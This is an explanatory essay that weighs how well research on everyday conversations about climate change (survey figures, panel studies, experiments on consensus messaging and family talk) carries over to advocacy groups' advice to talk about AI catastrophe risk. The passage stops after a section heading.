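# How far research on climate change conversations applies to AI catastrophe risk

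## What is being carried over from climate research to AI risk?

Climate conversations are informal talks about climate change with family, friends or acquaintances. Social scientists have spent more than fifteen years measuring how often people have these conversations, what correlates with having them more often, and what they change. AI catastrophe risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Organisations that worry about this risk now give the public much the same advice as climate communicators do, to talk about it with the people around them, but they have far less research on AI to support it. How much of the climate research they can apply depends on whether the conditions behind each finding also hold for AI.

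### The advice to talk

Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University, said in her TED talk *The most important thing you can do to fight climate change* (2018) that talking about it is "the number one thing we can do". The talk has more than four million views. According to Amara's transcript, she said that about 70% of Americans agreed that the climate was changing, but only about 40% expected it to affect them personally, and most did not discuss it. She argued that disputing the science with someone whose identity rests on rejecting it makes that person more resistant. She therefore advised speakers to begin with a value that both people hold, such as parenthood, faith or fishing, connect climate change to it, and then move on to solutions.

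Hayhoe later made a more modest claim, telling High Country News in August 2026 that a conversation is "the first step" and that "talking catalyzes action". This is easier to defend, because a first step need not be the most important one. She did not, on either occasion, compare the effect of talking with that of voting, donating or insulating a house, so the ranking in the talk's title is best read as an experienced speaker's judgement.

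Other climate communicators give the same advice with a different emphasis. Climate Outreach, a British charity, argues that people judge what matters by what they hear family, friends, colleagues and neighbours discussing. Bella Zanin of the University of Bath goes further, saying that the speaker need not convince anyone. In her account, most people already care but do not know that others do, and talking corrects that mistake.

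AI organisations' advice on talking to others about AI risk is often a single line. On its *Protect what's human* page, the Future of Life Institute asks visitors to tell family and friends about the urgent need for action. PauseAI's *Take action* page lists talking to people in one's life alongside protests and emails to politicians, and adds that supporters should get those people to act, which is much more than telling them one cares.

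The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends six steps: starting with shared values, avoiding jargon, pointing to real incidents, telling one's own story, listening first, and leaving the other person with some hope. Several of these resemble climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe's advice on talking about climate change. The Center may have taken them from climate communicators or arrived at them independently, but it does not report having tested them in conversations about AI.

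ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk from AI, explicitly compares AI with climate change in *Talking to friends and the public*. It tells supporters to begin with what the listener already cares about. Its first sample line is that humanity created the threat of climate change by developing powerful technologies without fully understanding their impact, that AI is at a similar point, and that there might be no second chance to correct course. Later samples use bridges, aircraft, facial recognition and nuclear reactors. ControlAI supports its case with quotations from the heads of AI companies and from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. These quotations bear on whether the danger is real, but not on whether telling a friend about it does any good. The climate comparison is also weak for listeners who doubt that climate change is an existential threat, because it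 gives them a second claim to doubt.

The AI groups do not agree on tone, either. ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety tell their supporters to admit uncertainty, while PauseAI tells its supporters to leave out hedges by default in public communication. Climate research could help settle a disagreement like this, but only if its results hold for AI.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, offers five lessons for people working on AI safety. The campaigner argues that climate advocates presented the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, which the science never described, treated adaptation as surrender, misjudged China, relied on facts and fear to persuade, and expected too much from crises. Only the lesson about facts and fear has much to do with conversation. The campaigner thinks AI safety advocates lead with what worries technical experts, and cites an Anthropic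 survey in which 64% of respondents named job loss as a concern and 27% named rogue AI, which came last. The essay is useful as first-hand testimony, but it does not measure whether conversations about everyday concerns worked better.

The campaigner also lists differences between climate change and AI risk. A handful of companies build frontier AI, while billions of people emit carbon. AI also offers large benefits, which make restraint harder to argue for, and AI safety advocates do not yet have the scientific consensus that climate scientists built over decades. The lack of consensus matters a great deal for conversations about AI risk, because several of the climate findings involve what people believe about scientific agreement.

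### Three kinds of climate finding

The advice to "talk about it" draws on three kinds of evidence about climate conversations: how often people talk, what predicts talking, and what effects talking has. A finding transfers if it also holds for conversations about AI catastrophe risk, and what this requires is different for each kind of evidence.

The finding that people rarely discuss climate change carries over to AI if they discuss AI catastrophe about as rarely. Anyone can check this by asking the public the same question about AI, without a theory of why people stay quiet. Not much follows from the answer, though, because silence about a subject is a problem only if talking would achieve something.

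A predictor of discussion is anything associated with talking more often, whether or not it causes the talking. *Breaking the climate silence* (Orr, Borth and colleagues, 2025) used three waves of a national US survey and found that worry, perceived risk, social norms, exposure to media coverage and perceived scientific agreement (the share of experts a person believes to hold a view) all predicted discussion. Some raw differences are large. In a December 2022 survey analysed by the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication (2023), 76% of people who heard others talk about global warming at least once a month discussed it themselves at least occasionally, against 22% of people who heard others less often. The researchers warned that such data cannot show what causes what. For example, people who often raise the subject will also hear others talk about it in reply.

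A predictor of how much people talk about climate change can transfer to AI in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, the same correlation appears for AI. In the strong sense, changing the predictor would also change how much people talk about AI, which is what a campaigner who wants more conversation needs.

The advice depends most on evidence about the effects of talking. *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* (Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) linked discussion to later increases in perceived scientific agreement. For a result like this to transfer, conversations about AI would also have to increase perceived expert agreement, and they may not. People who talk about climate change can pass on the fact that nearly all climate scientists accept human-caused warming, but there may be less agreement among AI experts to report. The Center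 for AI Safety's own guide calls expert disagreement a recurring theme in AI.

An invented example shows how a correlation can recur without the mechanism behind it. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people who are worried about climate change and 100 who are not, and finds that 50 of the worried and 30 of the unworried talk about it regularly. Suppose also that worry causes the difference, so that an unworried person who becomes worried starts to talk as worried people do. A campaign that worried all of the unworried would then lead about 20 more people to talk about climate change regularly.

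Now suppose the pollster interviews 200 people about AI catastrophe and gets the same figures, with 50 of the 100 worried people and 30 of the 100 unworried people talking about it. This time, half of the 200 work in software offices where the subject comes up at lunch. Whether or not they are worried, 60% of people in those offices talk about it and 20% of people elsewhere do. The offices also make people worry, so 75 of the 100 worried people work in one, compared with 25 of the 100 unworried. That gives 45 plus 5 talkers among the worried and 15 plus 15 among the unworried. Because worry doesn't affect whether people talk in this case, the same campaign would frighten 100 people and produce no new talkers. A pollster who asked only about worry and talking could not tell the two cases apart.

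### How often people talk about climate change

The standard American question is "How often do you discuss global warming with your family and friends?", with the answers "never", "rarely", "occasionally" and "often". It is part of a series of national surveys that began in 2008. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and its partner centre at George Mason University, reports the April 2026 round, in which 31% of 1,068 adults discussed global warming "occasionally" (27%) or "often" (4%), and 69% did so "rarely" (34%) or "never" (35%). In the same survey, 66% were at least somewhat worried about global warming, about twice the share who discussed it at least occasionally.

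In her 2018 talk, Hayhoe said that two-thirds of Americans "never" talk about climate change, but the survey results come near two-thirds only if they include people who "rarely" talk about it.

The choice of answer options makes a large difference to the results. In November 2025 the same two centres used a version with counted frequencies, and their Fall 2025 report puts 20% of 1,146 adults at "a few times a month" or more, 36% at "a few times a year" and 44% at "never". The "never" share is 9 points higher than in April 2026. The different options probably explain this gap, since a person who last mentioned global warming two years ago will pick "rarely" if it is offered, but "never" if the next option up is "a few times a year". It is less likely that so many silent people began talking within five months, when worry barely moved (64%, then 66%). Another American study, *The Relationship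 between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage*, found that 23% reported conversations several times a month or more, and compares this with a 2020 result of 36% on the standard question.

Two figures in the November survey also appear inconsistent. One American in five said they discuss global warming with family and friends at least a few times a month, but only 14% said they hear people they know talk about it at least once a month. People who discuss the subject with someone would normally hear that person talk about it too, so some respondents must be overcounting their own conversations or forgetting what the other person said. Both figures are rough estimates from memory.

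British pollsters have asked different questions. Zanin cites an April 2025 survey by Climate Barometer, a British polling project, in which 56% of 2,796 adults rarely or never shared their opinions about climate change in day-to-day life. That is 13 points below the 69% of Americans who rarely or never discuss it, even though sharing an opinion is narrower than discussing a subject. She also mentions an Irish figure of 33% who discuss climate change with family and friends "often", compared with 4% in the US.

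The Scottish Government's *Scottish Climate Survey* for 2024 to 2025 asked how often people had spoken to others about climate change in the last month. It found that 39% had done so at least once a week, 36% once or twice, and 22% not at all. In an earlier Scottish Government survey that asked about the past year, only 9% answered "never", while the weekly share was nearly the same at 36%. The two surveys drew their samples differently, but a year also gives people more chances than a month to have had at least one conversation.

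*'They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It'* has the closest American match to the Scottish question. It asked 805 people about climate conversations in the past month, and only 37% reported having one, against 75% in Scotland. Some of that gap may be real, but some may come from the scoring. The 37% includes only people who reported talking a "moderate" or "great" amount, so it may leave out people who had made a passing remark.

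The choice of climate figure affects any comparison with AI. If a pollster found that 25% of Americans discuss AI catastrophe at least a few times a month, that would be more than the 20% for climate change from November 2025, but it would look like less than the 31% from April 2026. Only the comparison with the November 2025 figure uses the same measure.

### Surveys, coefficients and norms

Most of these figures come from one-time surveys, which can establish that worried people talk more, but not whether the worry or the talking came first. In a panel study, researchers question the same people two or more times, so they can check whether people who talked more at the start had become more worried by the end. This helps with the order of events but does not settle the cause, since something the researchers did not measure, such as a new job or a new partner, could increase both.

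The long American series consists mainly of one-time surveys of different people, rather than a panel. Of the 1,068 adults surveyed in April 2026, only 298 had taken part in an earlier round. The series can track the public as a whole, but the total could stay steady even if many people started talking and as many others stopped.

Researchers often express the strength of a relationship as a standardized coefficient (β), which is the number of standard deviations by which one measure differs when another is one standard deviation higher, other things held equal. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. For example, people might estimate the percentage of scientists who agree on something, and their estimates might have a standard deviation of 25 points. If the β between talking and the estimate is 0.2, someone who talks one standard deviation more than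 an otherwise similar person gives, on average, an estimate 5 points higher. Standardized coefficients make measures on different scales comparable. But β depends on how spread out the answers are, so equal coefficients for climate and AI need not mean equal effects in points.

In this research, social norms are a person's beliefs about their family and friends. A descriptive norm is a belief about what family and friends do, and an injunctive norm is a belief about what they expect the person to do. Someone may perceive a descriptive norm against flying if their sister has given it up, and an injunctive norm if she would be disappointed to hear that they had flown. In April 2026, 33% of Americans thought their family and friends made at least a moderate effort to reduce global warming, and 39% thought their own action was at least moderately important to family and friends.

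In the December 2022 data, people who perceived stronger norms of either kind were more likely to discuss global warming at least occasionally. The shares were 66% versus 20% for descriptive norms and 61% versus 20% for injunctive norms. But these questions are about action on climate change, and most people can picture a friend installing a heat pump, buying a smaller car or eating less meat. It is much less clear what a friend's effort to reduce AI catastrophe risk would look like, or whether anyone would notice it, so a researcher could not adapt the questions simply by replacing "climate change" with "AI catastrophe risk".

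### Where the two topics differ

Four differences between the topics affect how well findings about climate conversations apply to AI risk. People can feel and talk about the weather, but AI catastrophe has no direct equivalent. Public concern about AI catastrophe is much more recent, so people have had less time to form habits of discussing or avoiding it. Many people use chatbots every day, which gives them a familiar way to start talking about AI, though not necessarily about catastrophe. Opinion about AI risk is also less divided by political party, which may remove one of the reasons people avoid the topic.

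## What does talking about climate change do to the people who talk?

The most direct evidence comes from Goldberg and colleagues, who found a small link between talking about climate change and higher estimates of scientific agreement some months later. Their study was not an experiment. Other researchers have run experiments, but most of these test situations somewhat different from an ordinary conversation between friends.

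### The 2015 panel

Goldberg and colleagues surveyed 1,263 US adults between 27 February and 10 March 2015. About seven months later, 905 of them (72%) answered the same questions again. The researchers kept all 1,263 people in the analysis and estimated the missing answers statistically.

Respondents answered the standard four-option question about discussing global warming and estimated what percentage of climate scientists think human-caused global warming is happening. They also said whether they themselves believed it was happening, what they thought caused it and how worried they were.

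The researchers then fitted a cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether talking in the first wave predicts perceived agreement in the second, and whether perceived agreement in the first wave predicts talking in the second. Each prediction adjusts for the person's earlier answer to the question being predicted. In effect, they compared people who gave the same estimate in March and checked whether those who talked more in March gave a higher estimate in the autumn.

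People who talked more about climate change in March perceived more agreement in the autumn, with a standardized coefficient (β) of 0.080 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.029 to 0.131. People who perceived more agreement in March also talked more in the autumn, and this link was about as strong (β = 0.100, interval 0.042 to 0.156).

Goldberg and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which talking teaches people about the scientific consensus and knowing about the consensus leads them to talk more. The loop is weak by their own figures. Someone who talks one standard deviation more would later perceive 0.080 standard deviations more agreement, which would predict only 0.080 × 0.100 = 0.008 standard deviations more talking another seven months later.

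The researchers also found that people whose estimates of agreement rose between the waves became surer that global warming was happening and human-caused, and worried more. In a chain from talking to perceived agreement to belief, multiplying the two links gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the association between talking and belief that runs through perceived agreement. The table gives the indirect effects for chains that begin with talking and those that begin with perceived agreement.

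| Outcome | Talking, then perceived agreement, then outcome | Perceived agreement, then talking, then outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that global warming is happening | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Worry | 0.018 | 0.007 |

The largest of these, 0.025, is only a fortieth of a standard deviation. The published confidence intervals also look too narrow. For the belief that global warming is happening, the interval runs from 0.013 to 0.016, although the first link in that chain could be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.131. A product is unlikely to be that precise when one of its factors is so uncertain.

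Increases in talking had a direct link to increases in worry, separate from any link through perceived agreement, but no direct link to either belief. This may be because people pick up a friend's concern even when the friend passes on no facts. That would matter for AI catastrophe risk, because a direct link to worry does not require experts to agree. However, the researchers measured both increases over the same seven months, so people may have become worried first and then begun to talk more.

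### How large is 0.080?

To convert the coefficient into points on the 0 to 100 scale, we assume that people's estimates have a standard deviation of 23 points. *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2018) reports standard deviations of 23.1 and 23.4 for the two waves of this panel, though it gives a slightly different wording of the question.

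If two people both estimated in March that 60% of climate scientists agreed, but one talked about global warming one standard deviation more than the other, the more talkative person's estimate in the autumn would be about 1.8 percentage points higher on average (0.080 × 23). The confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 3.0 points.

A standard deviation of talking is easier to picture as steps on the scale, such as from "rarely" to "occasionally". Scored from 1 to 4, Americans' answers in April 2026 have a standard deviation of 0.88. If the 2015 answers were spread about as widely, which is a second assumption, one step would predict a rise of 1.8 ÷ 0.88, or about 2.1 points. Goldberg gave a similar figure of 2 to 3 points per step in the Los Angeles Times' *Want to do something about global warming?* and called the effect modest.

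The panel's average estimate rose 2.7 points over the same months, from 64.7 to 67.4, from all causes combined. The usual figure for actual agreement among climate scientists is 97%, so the average respondent started about 32 points too low. One more step of talking would close about a fifteenth of that gap.

Orth (2024) proposed treating cross-lagged coefficients of 0.03 as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large, which makes 0.080 a medium effect. These benchmarks only show how the effect compares with other cross-lagged effects, not whether two points on this scale are worth a campaign.

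### What two waves leave open

The survey asked respondents how much they talked about global warming, but it did not question their friends. It also did not distinguish people who raised the subject from people who listened while someone else did. Someone who plans to bring up global warming at dinner may read about it beforehand and learn that scientists agree, without teaching anyone else at the table. Goldberg and colleagues suggest encouraging people who care about climate change to talk to those who care less, but this would work only if the listeners changed, and the study has no separate data on them.

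The researchers also did not assign anyone to talk more or less, and 2015 was an unusual year. Pope Francis published an encyclical on the environment in June and urged action on climate change during a visit to the United States in September. The October 2015 survey by the Yale and George Mason centres found that 35% of Americans discussed global warming at least occasionally, up from 26% in the spring, and that 57% were worried about it, up 5 points. One in five Catholics said the Pope's position had influenced their views, compared with one in twenty other Americans. *The Francis Effect* (2015), from the George Mason center, also followed a panel from spring to autumn and attributed part of the rise in public engagement to the Pope's teachings.

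People who were already discussing global warming in March were probably more likely to follow the Pope's visit, and they could have learned about scientific agreement from the coverage. This unequal exposure could explain why people who talked more in March gave higher estimates later, whereas news that reached everyone equally could not. The coefficient would then be positive even if nobody had learned anything from the conversations.

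Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, identified a more general problem. People differ in lasting ways, and adjusting for one earlier answer does not fully account for those differences. Using algebra and simulations, they showed that researchers who ignore this can find influences that do not exist, misjudge which of two influences is stronger, or get the sign of an influence wrong.

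An invented example shows how this could happen with talking and perceived agreement. Suppose people who like science talk more about global warming and also give higher estimates of agreement, but talking and estimates don't affect each other. Suppose the two correlate at 0.2, whether researchers measure both in March or one in March and the other in the autumn. Suppose also that people's estimates in March and the autumn correlate at 0.6, and their talking at 0.5.

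To find the coefficient from talking to later estimates, start with the correlation of 0.2, subtract the part that the March estimate already accounts for, and divide by a factor that corrects for the overlap between the two predictors:

(0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2²) = 0.08 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.083

The coefficient from estimates to later talking works the same way:

(0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2²) = 0.10 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.104

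The coefficients in the example are almost the same as the published ones, 0.080 and 0.100, although nobody in the example learned anything from a conversation. Goldberg and colleagues may still be right, but they cannot rule out this explanation with two waves of data.

Hamaker and colleagues proposed an alternative that estimates a stable level for each person and then analyzes departures from it. A researcher would test whether people give higher estimates than they usually do after talking more than they usually do. This requires at least three waves of data.

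Some researchers still defend the cross-lagged panel model, but *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* argues against them. Orth found no significant difference in average effect size between this older model and the alternative. This suggests that switching to the alternative does not usually eliminate an effect, though any particular effect might still disappear.

### The dispute over perceived agreement

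The second half of the path, from perceived agreement to belief and worry, is the core of the "gateway belief model". In this model, people who learn that scientists agree revise their own beliefs, which makes them worry more and support action. Goldberg's three co-authors and another colleague developed the model, and other researchers have challenged it.

In 2018, the psychologists John Kerr and Marc Wilson tested part of the model by surveying 356 psychology students in New Zealand twice, five months apart. They concluded that perceived scientific agreement did not strongly influence later beliefs. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the students' average answers had hardly changed between the surveys, and that the sample was too uniform for a reliable test. The sample was 78% female, and the students' average estimate of scientific agreement was already 78%.

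The first objection is weak, because an average can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. The second is stronger, because if nearly everyone already gives similar answers, there is little variation left to predict anything with.

Van der Linden and colleagues then ran a similar analysis on the 2015 American panel and found that perceived agreement did predict later belief that humans cause global warming (β = 0.24). The link held for both liberals (0.35) and conservatives (0.18). But Goldberg's team used the same panel and the same type of model, so the two results are not independent evidence, and both have the weakness that Hamaker's team described. Belief also predicted later perceived agreement (β = 0.16), which suggests that part of the chain from talking to belief may run in the other direction, with some people adjusting their view of what scientists think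 to fit what they already believe.

Both sides have also run experiments, which can separate cause from effect. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, randomly assigned 6,301 Americans either to read that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening or to do a word-sorting task. The message raised perceived agreement, which led to changes in belief and worry, and it also increased support for public action. Kerr and Wilson (2018), who doubted the panel evidence, reached a similar conclusion about beliefs in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, where they supplied the information themselves.

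Other results are less favourable. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017) reanalysed the experiment that introduced the model and found that people who saw the consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or support for action. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, tested the message on 1,048 Americans, either alone or near the end of a news story about climate change and the price of beer. Both versions raised perceived scientific agreement, but neither changed other climate attitudes. The sample's average estimate of that agreement was 83%, which left less room to raise it than in the general public.

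The consensus message did better in a more recent test of popular climate messages on 13,000 Americans. According to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy*, the most successful messages stressed scientific agreement and warned readers about fake debates. These messages changed beliefs, but none of the messages tested led people to donate more to environmental causes.

The experiments leave little doubt that people raise their estimate of scientific agreement when someone tells them the figure, but the results differ on how much else changes. The experiments gave people the exact number in a single sentence, whereas a step up in talking predicts a rise of only about two points in the estimate. Any effect of ordinary conversation on belief by this route is therefore likely to be very small.

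### Children and their parents

Lawson and colleagues at North Carolina State University (2019) came closer to an experiment on family conversation. They recruited 26 middle-school science teachers in coastal North Carolina and randomly assigned half to teach a climate curriculum. Pupils aged 10 to 14 did four classroom activities and an outdoor project, and interviewed their parents. The interview questions were about local changes, such as the weather, and didn't mention climate change by name. The researchers surveyed 292 parents from 238 families at the beginning and end of the school year, and measured their concern on a scale from −8 to +8.

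Concern rose in both groups, but it rose by 4.29 points more among parents whose children took the curriculum. The children's own concern rose by 2.05 points more than in the control group. Fathers and conservative parents had been the least concerned, and their concern rose the most. The effect on parents, whom the teachers did not teach, is far larger than any effect in the 2015 panel.

It is harder to say how much of the change came from talking. The children brought home a whole curriculum, and Scientific American reports that parents were also invited to see the outdoor projects. Gains were 0.4 points larger for each step on a five-point scale of how much families discussed climate change. But the researchers did not separately randomize how much families talked, so parents may have talked more because they were becoming concerned.

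The published regression does not support Lawson's claim that the rise in the children's concern fully explained the rise in their parents'. Each extra point of concern in a child went with about 0.8 points in the parent, but being in the curriculum group still added about 1.6 points after the researchers accounted for the child's change. Something besides the child's level of concern seems to have influenced the parents, and the interview is an obvious candidate.

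The findings about particular groups are shakier. The paper reports that children's concern had more influence on conservative parents and fathers, and that daughters had more influence than sons. It marks all three estimates as significant, but in the published table they are 1.8, 1.1 and 1.4 times their standard errors. Researchers usually call an estimate significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

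The study also had few classrooms. Five teachers withdrew after Hurricane Matthew disrupted the school year, four of them from the curriculum group. About 43% of eligible households took part. Because the effect was so large and came from so few teachers, the study should be repeated before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

### Conversations between people who disagree

In *Disagreement Among Friends*, McGrath (2025) studied conversations between a person who wants climate action and a sceptical friend or relative, which is the kind many campaigners have in mind. McGrath began the work after realising that no research showed such conversations would be useful, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Can conversations with friends bridge the partisan divide on climate change*.

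Eight pairs took part in 2023. Each week for four weeks, both partners read an excerpt from a popular book on climate change and then met by video for 30 to 90 minutes. Following an online guide, they set a shared goal, questioned each other about the reading and wrote down their reflections. They answered six questions about climate change on ten-point scales before and after the programme.

The sceptics moved towards their partners' views. Across the 16 participants, the shift was statistically significant on four of the six questions. It was largest on how high a priority climate action should be for the president and Congress, and that shift remained three months later. Participants did not become significantly more willing to change their own lifestyles, and the slight initial increase had disappeared by the three-month survey.

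McGrath's study had no control group, so the sceptics might have changed their views just from reading the book, or because they knew what the researchers hoped to see. The pairs were also unusual, because they came mainly through the networks of a climate advocacy organisation and both partners had agreed to spend several hours on a subject that many friends who disagree would rather avoid. The study gives some reason to think that a patient, structured series of conversations can change a listener, but much less reason to think that a casual remark can.

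*Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) reports a test of much shorter conversations, in which research assistants spoke from a script about climate change with 158 US residents on their doorsteps. This is an advance on most earlier work on the consensus message, which took place in the laboratory. But the research assistants were strangers, so residents did not trust them as they would a friend, and they did not have a friend's reasons for keeping quiet about climate change.

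### Getting people to talk

Even if conversations work, advice to have them is useful only if people take it, and one obstacle is a lack of confidence. Geiger, Swim and Fraser (2017) showed people who were concerned about climate change three short videos, made by the New England Aquarium, that explained its causes and some solutions. According to a summary by Dayton, Scherkoske and colleagues in *Evaluation of online training to promote peer diffusion of climate change activism*, the videos made viewers more confident about discussing climate change, which helped to explain why they were more willing to do so. Viewers who became more willing to talk may not have gone on to do it.

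Dayton's team then measured the conversations themselves in a randomized trial published in 2024. Half of the 622 American participants took a short online course on talking to family and friends about climate action, such as voting, writing to politicians or donating. The course covered why to talk, whom to approach and how, and ended with an exercise in planning their next conversation. The other half took an equally long course on encouraging people to get vaccinated against COVID-19.

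A month later, the odds of finding it difficult to start a conversation about climate action were 38% lower in the climate group than in the control group (odds ratio 0.62, interval 0.41 to 0.94). But the climate group was no more likely to have had such a conversation in the past month (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.57 to 1.27), though the interval allows for a modest increase or a larger decrease. Its members also did not take more climate action themselves.

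Right after the climate course, about 80% of those who took it said it had prepared them to talk to others. Dayton and colleagues suggest that the subject becomes less of a priority for people unless something reminds them of it, and they propose follow-up texts or emails. A month after the climate course, only half of those who took it correctly remembered which training they had taken, so they may have needed such reminders.

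## What takes the place of the weather in a conversation about AI risk?

If people need a reminder to talk about climate change, as Dayton and colleagues suggest, the weather can provide one. It is an experienced cue, something people see or feel that brings a risk to mind and gives them a reason to mention it. AI catastrophe has no such cue, so people who worry about it need another opening or have to raise the subject without one.

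### What people talk about

In June 2021, Carl Latkin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University ran the survey in which 37% of respondents reported a climate conversation in the past month. They asked those people what they had talked about, and asked the rest why they hadn't had such a conversation. *‘They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It’* groups the written answers by theme. The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, so they do not represent the country.

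Weather was the most common subject. Up to 106 (36%) of the 298 people who described their conversations had talked about it. That total combines 72 mentions of changing patterns, such as drought, wildfires or longer seasons, and 34 of more frequent extremes, such as hurricanes and heat waves. One respondent's family in western Colorado had smelled smoke from a forest fire in California and talked about whether global warming was to blame. A gardener had discussed the longer growing season with other growers.

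Latkin and colleagues write that very few people discussed action. By their own counts, up to 53 people (18%) did, half as many as discussed the weather. However, most of them talked about individual steps such as recycling. Only 13 people mentioned policies, and one mentioned writing to elected officials.

The survey closed on 23 June, three days before a heat wave pushed temperatures in Portland and Seattle well above 100°F (38°C), and before that year's major wildfires and hurricanes. Weather therefore led the list without a record-breaking disaster that week, although some respondents mentioned earlier events, such as the winter storm in Texas.

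The table shows why the other respondents had not talked about climate change. Some gave more than one reason.

| Reason for not talking | People | Share of 485 |
|---|---|---|
| The subject did not come up | 149 | 31% |
| They did not care or worry about it, or it did not affect them | 118 | 24% |
| Other things mattered more | 92 | 19% |
| It was hard to discuss | 50 | 10% |
| They thought it was unreal, exaggerated or not a problem | 48 | 10% |
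| Talking would change nothing, or everyone's views were already known | 37 | 8% |
| They were too busy | 15 | 3% |

The most common single reason was that the subject did not come up. The paper's abstract gives low priority as the most common reason, but this is true only if low priority includes both people who did not care and people who had more pressing concerns.

That answer fits the idea that people need a cue, but saying a subject did not come up is close to repeating that nobody raised it. It is also more comfortable than admitting to indifference or embarrassment. Still, concern can't be the only thing that matters, because 35% of the people who called global warming "extremely important" to them personally had not talked about it in the past month.

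### Who talks, and why others keep quiet

Orr and colleagues studied the predictors of discussion in a larger and more representative sample of more than 3,000 people, surveyed in 2020 and 2021. Published accounts of their results conflict on whether perceived scientific agreement predicted discussion. The abstract lists it among the significant predictors, but Kluger (2025), in *How To Encourage More People to Talk About Climate Change*, lists it as one of three factors that did not predict discussion, along with certainty that global warming is happening and belief that humans cause it.

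Orr told Kluger that these three factors may still work indirectly, by making people worry. If she is right, believing that experts agree leads people to talk mainly because it worries them. People who worry about AI catastrophe for some other reason could then talk about it without thinking that most experts agree.

Kluger also presents the study as showing which factors led people to discuss global warming, but one-time surveys cannot show that. Media exposure, for example, may predict discussion because people who have just discussed global warming are more likely to notice the next news story about it.

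Psychologists and sociologists have offered different explanations of why people concerned about climate change keep quiet. Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, argue that such people underestimate how many others share their concern, a mistake called pluralistic ignorance. They asked 305 students at Pennsylvania State University, none of whom had said they doubted climate change, to imagine being in a study group in a library. The group gets distracted and starts talking about the weather, and the student thinks of mentioning climate change.

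The students rated how likely they would be to discuss climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who thought most other students doubted climate change averaged −0.85, while those who correctly thought most were concerned averaged −0.23. Even students who expected a sympathetic audience leaned slightly against discussing it, although the group was already talking about the weather.

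In a second experiment, Geiger and Swim told 194 students that they would soon discuss climate change in small groups, then showed them a false graph of the opinions in the room. Students were more willing to take part if the graph showed that most others agreed with them. In both experiments, students with an unsympathetic audience were less willing to talk partly because they expected to seem less competent. The researchers did not find that a fear of being disliked had a similar effect. AI is also a technical subject, so people who want to mention AI catastrophe probably fear seeming less competent too.

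Few people in Latkin and colleagues' survey gave reasons of this kind. Only 16 of the 485 said they did not know enough, and 10 said the subject was too contentious or political. But people may not recognise their own fear of looking foolish, or may not want to write it down.

Sociologists have replied that people can stay silent without being mistaken. Kari Norgaard's 2011 book *Living in Denial* describes "norms of inattention", under which people know about climate change but have learned from those around them not to dwell on it. Wright and Irwin (2025), in *Not talking about climate change*, think this explanation is also incomplete because it omits the work people put into keeping their relationships pleasant.

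In *(Why) do people self-silence?*, a British Sociological Association summary of their research, Wright and Irwin describe people worried about climate change who kept quiet with certain friends to avoid seeming preachy or boring. One participant no longer raised the subject in front of a son who did not need "doom and gloom". The wish to spare someone gloom would apply at least as strongly to talk of human extinction.

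Wright and Irwin also found that cues matter more to some people than to others. Most of their very concerned respondents said they talked about climate change quite or very often. Most of the fairly concerned talked about it only "every now and again", usually because something specific prompted them. People who were not especially concerned let the subject drop if it came up. If AI risk is similar, a good opening would matter most to people who are moderately worried about it.

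### What makes the weather easy to mention

*How to talk to your friends about climate action* (Zanin, 2025) asks readers how often they chat about climate change, and its first example is when the weather has been "a bit crazy". Weather is a good opening partly because it recurs, so someone who lets one hot week pass without comment will get another chance. It is also local and shared, so two neighbours who have felt the same heat don't have to inform each other about it.

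Weather is also safe to mention. A remark about the heat commits the speaker to very little, and a listener who does not want to discuss climate change can talk about the garden instead. By contrast, the environmental activists in Howard's (2023) *Breaking climate justice ‘silence’ in everyday life* had to break a norm of pleasant, affirming conversation to bring up the moral side of climate change. But a conversation that opens with a safe remark may never get past it. Latkin and colleagues suspect that some of the climate conversations in their survey were little more than pleasantries.

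The political communication scholar David Karpf argued in CleanTechnica's *Why No One Is Talking About Climate Change, In 6 Charts* (2016) that climate change itself lacks "routinized events" to bring it into public conversation, whereas mass shootings regularly do this for gun violence. Reporters often cover heat waves and storms without connecting them to global warming, according to the article, so a storm is a cue for talking about climate change only if someone makes that connection.

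Hilary Boudet of Oregon State University and her colleagues studied how often communities link extreme weather to climate change, looking at 15 American communities that had gone through such weather between 2012 and 2015. According to Springer Nature Research Communities' *Do extreme weather events spur local discussion and action about climate change?*, more than half publicly discussed a link, but often as a marginal issue next to emergency response and economic recovery. Some interviewees thought that raising climate change during the recovery could look like using a tragedy for political ends. A disaster may therefore be a worse opening for a conversation than an odd warm spell, at least among the people it has hurt. The researchers suggest that places a disaster narrowly missed may be more receptive.

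Conditions in a community before the event also mattered. Oregon State University's *Partisanship and event characteristics shape climate change discussions after extreme weather* (2019) lists earlier local news coverage of climate change, the presence of environmental organisations, and political affiliation. People who had already heard the connection between climate change and extreme weather explained had less to work out for themselves when the flood or fire came.

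### How much experience changes opinion

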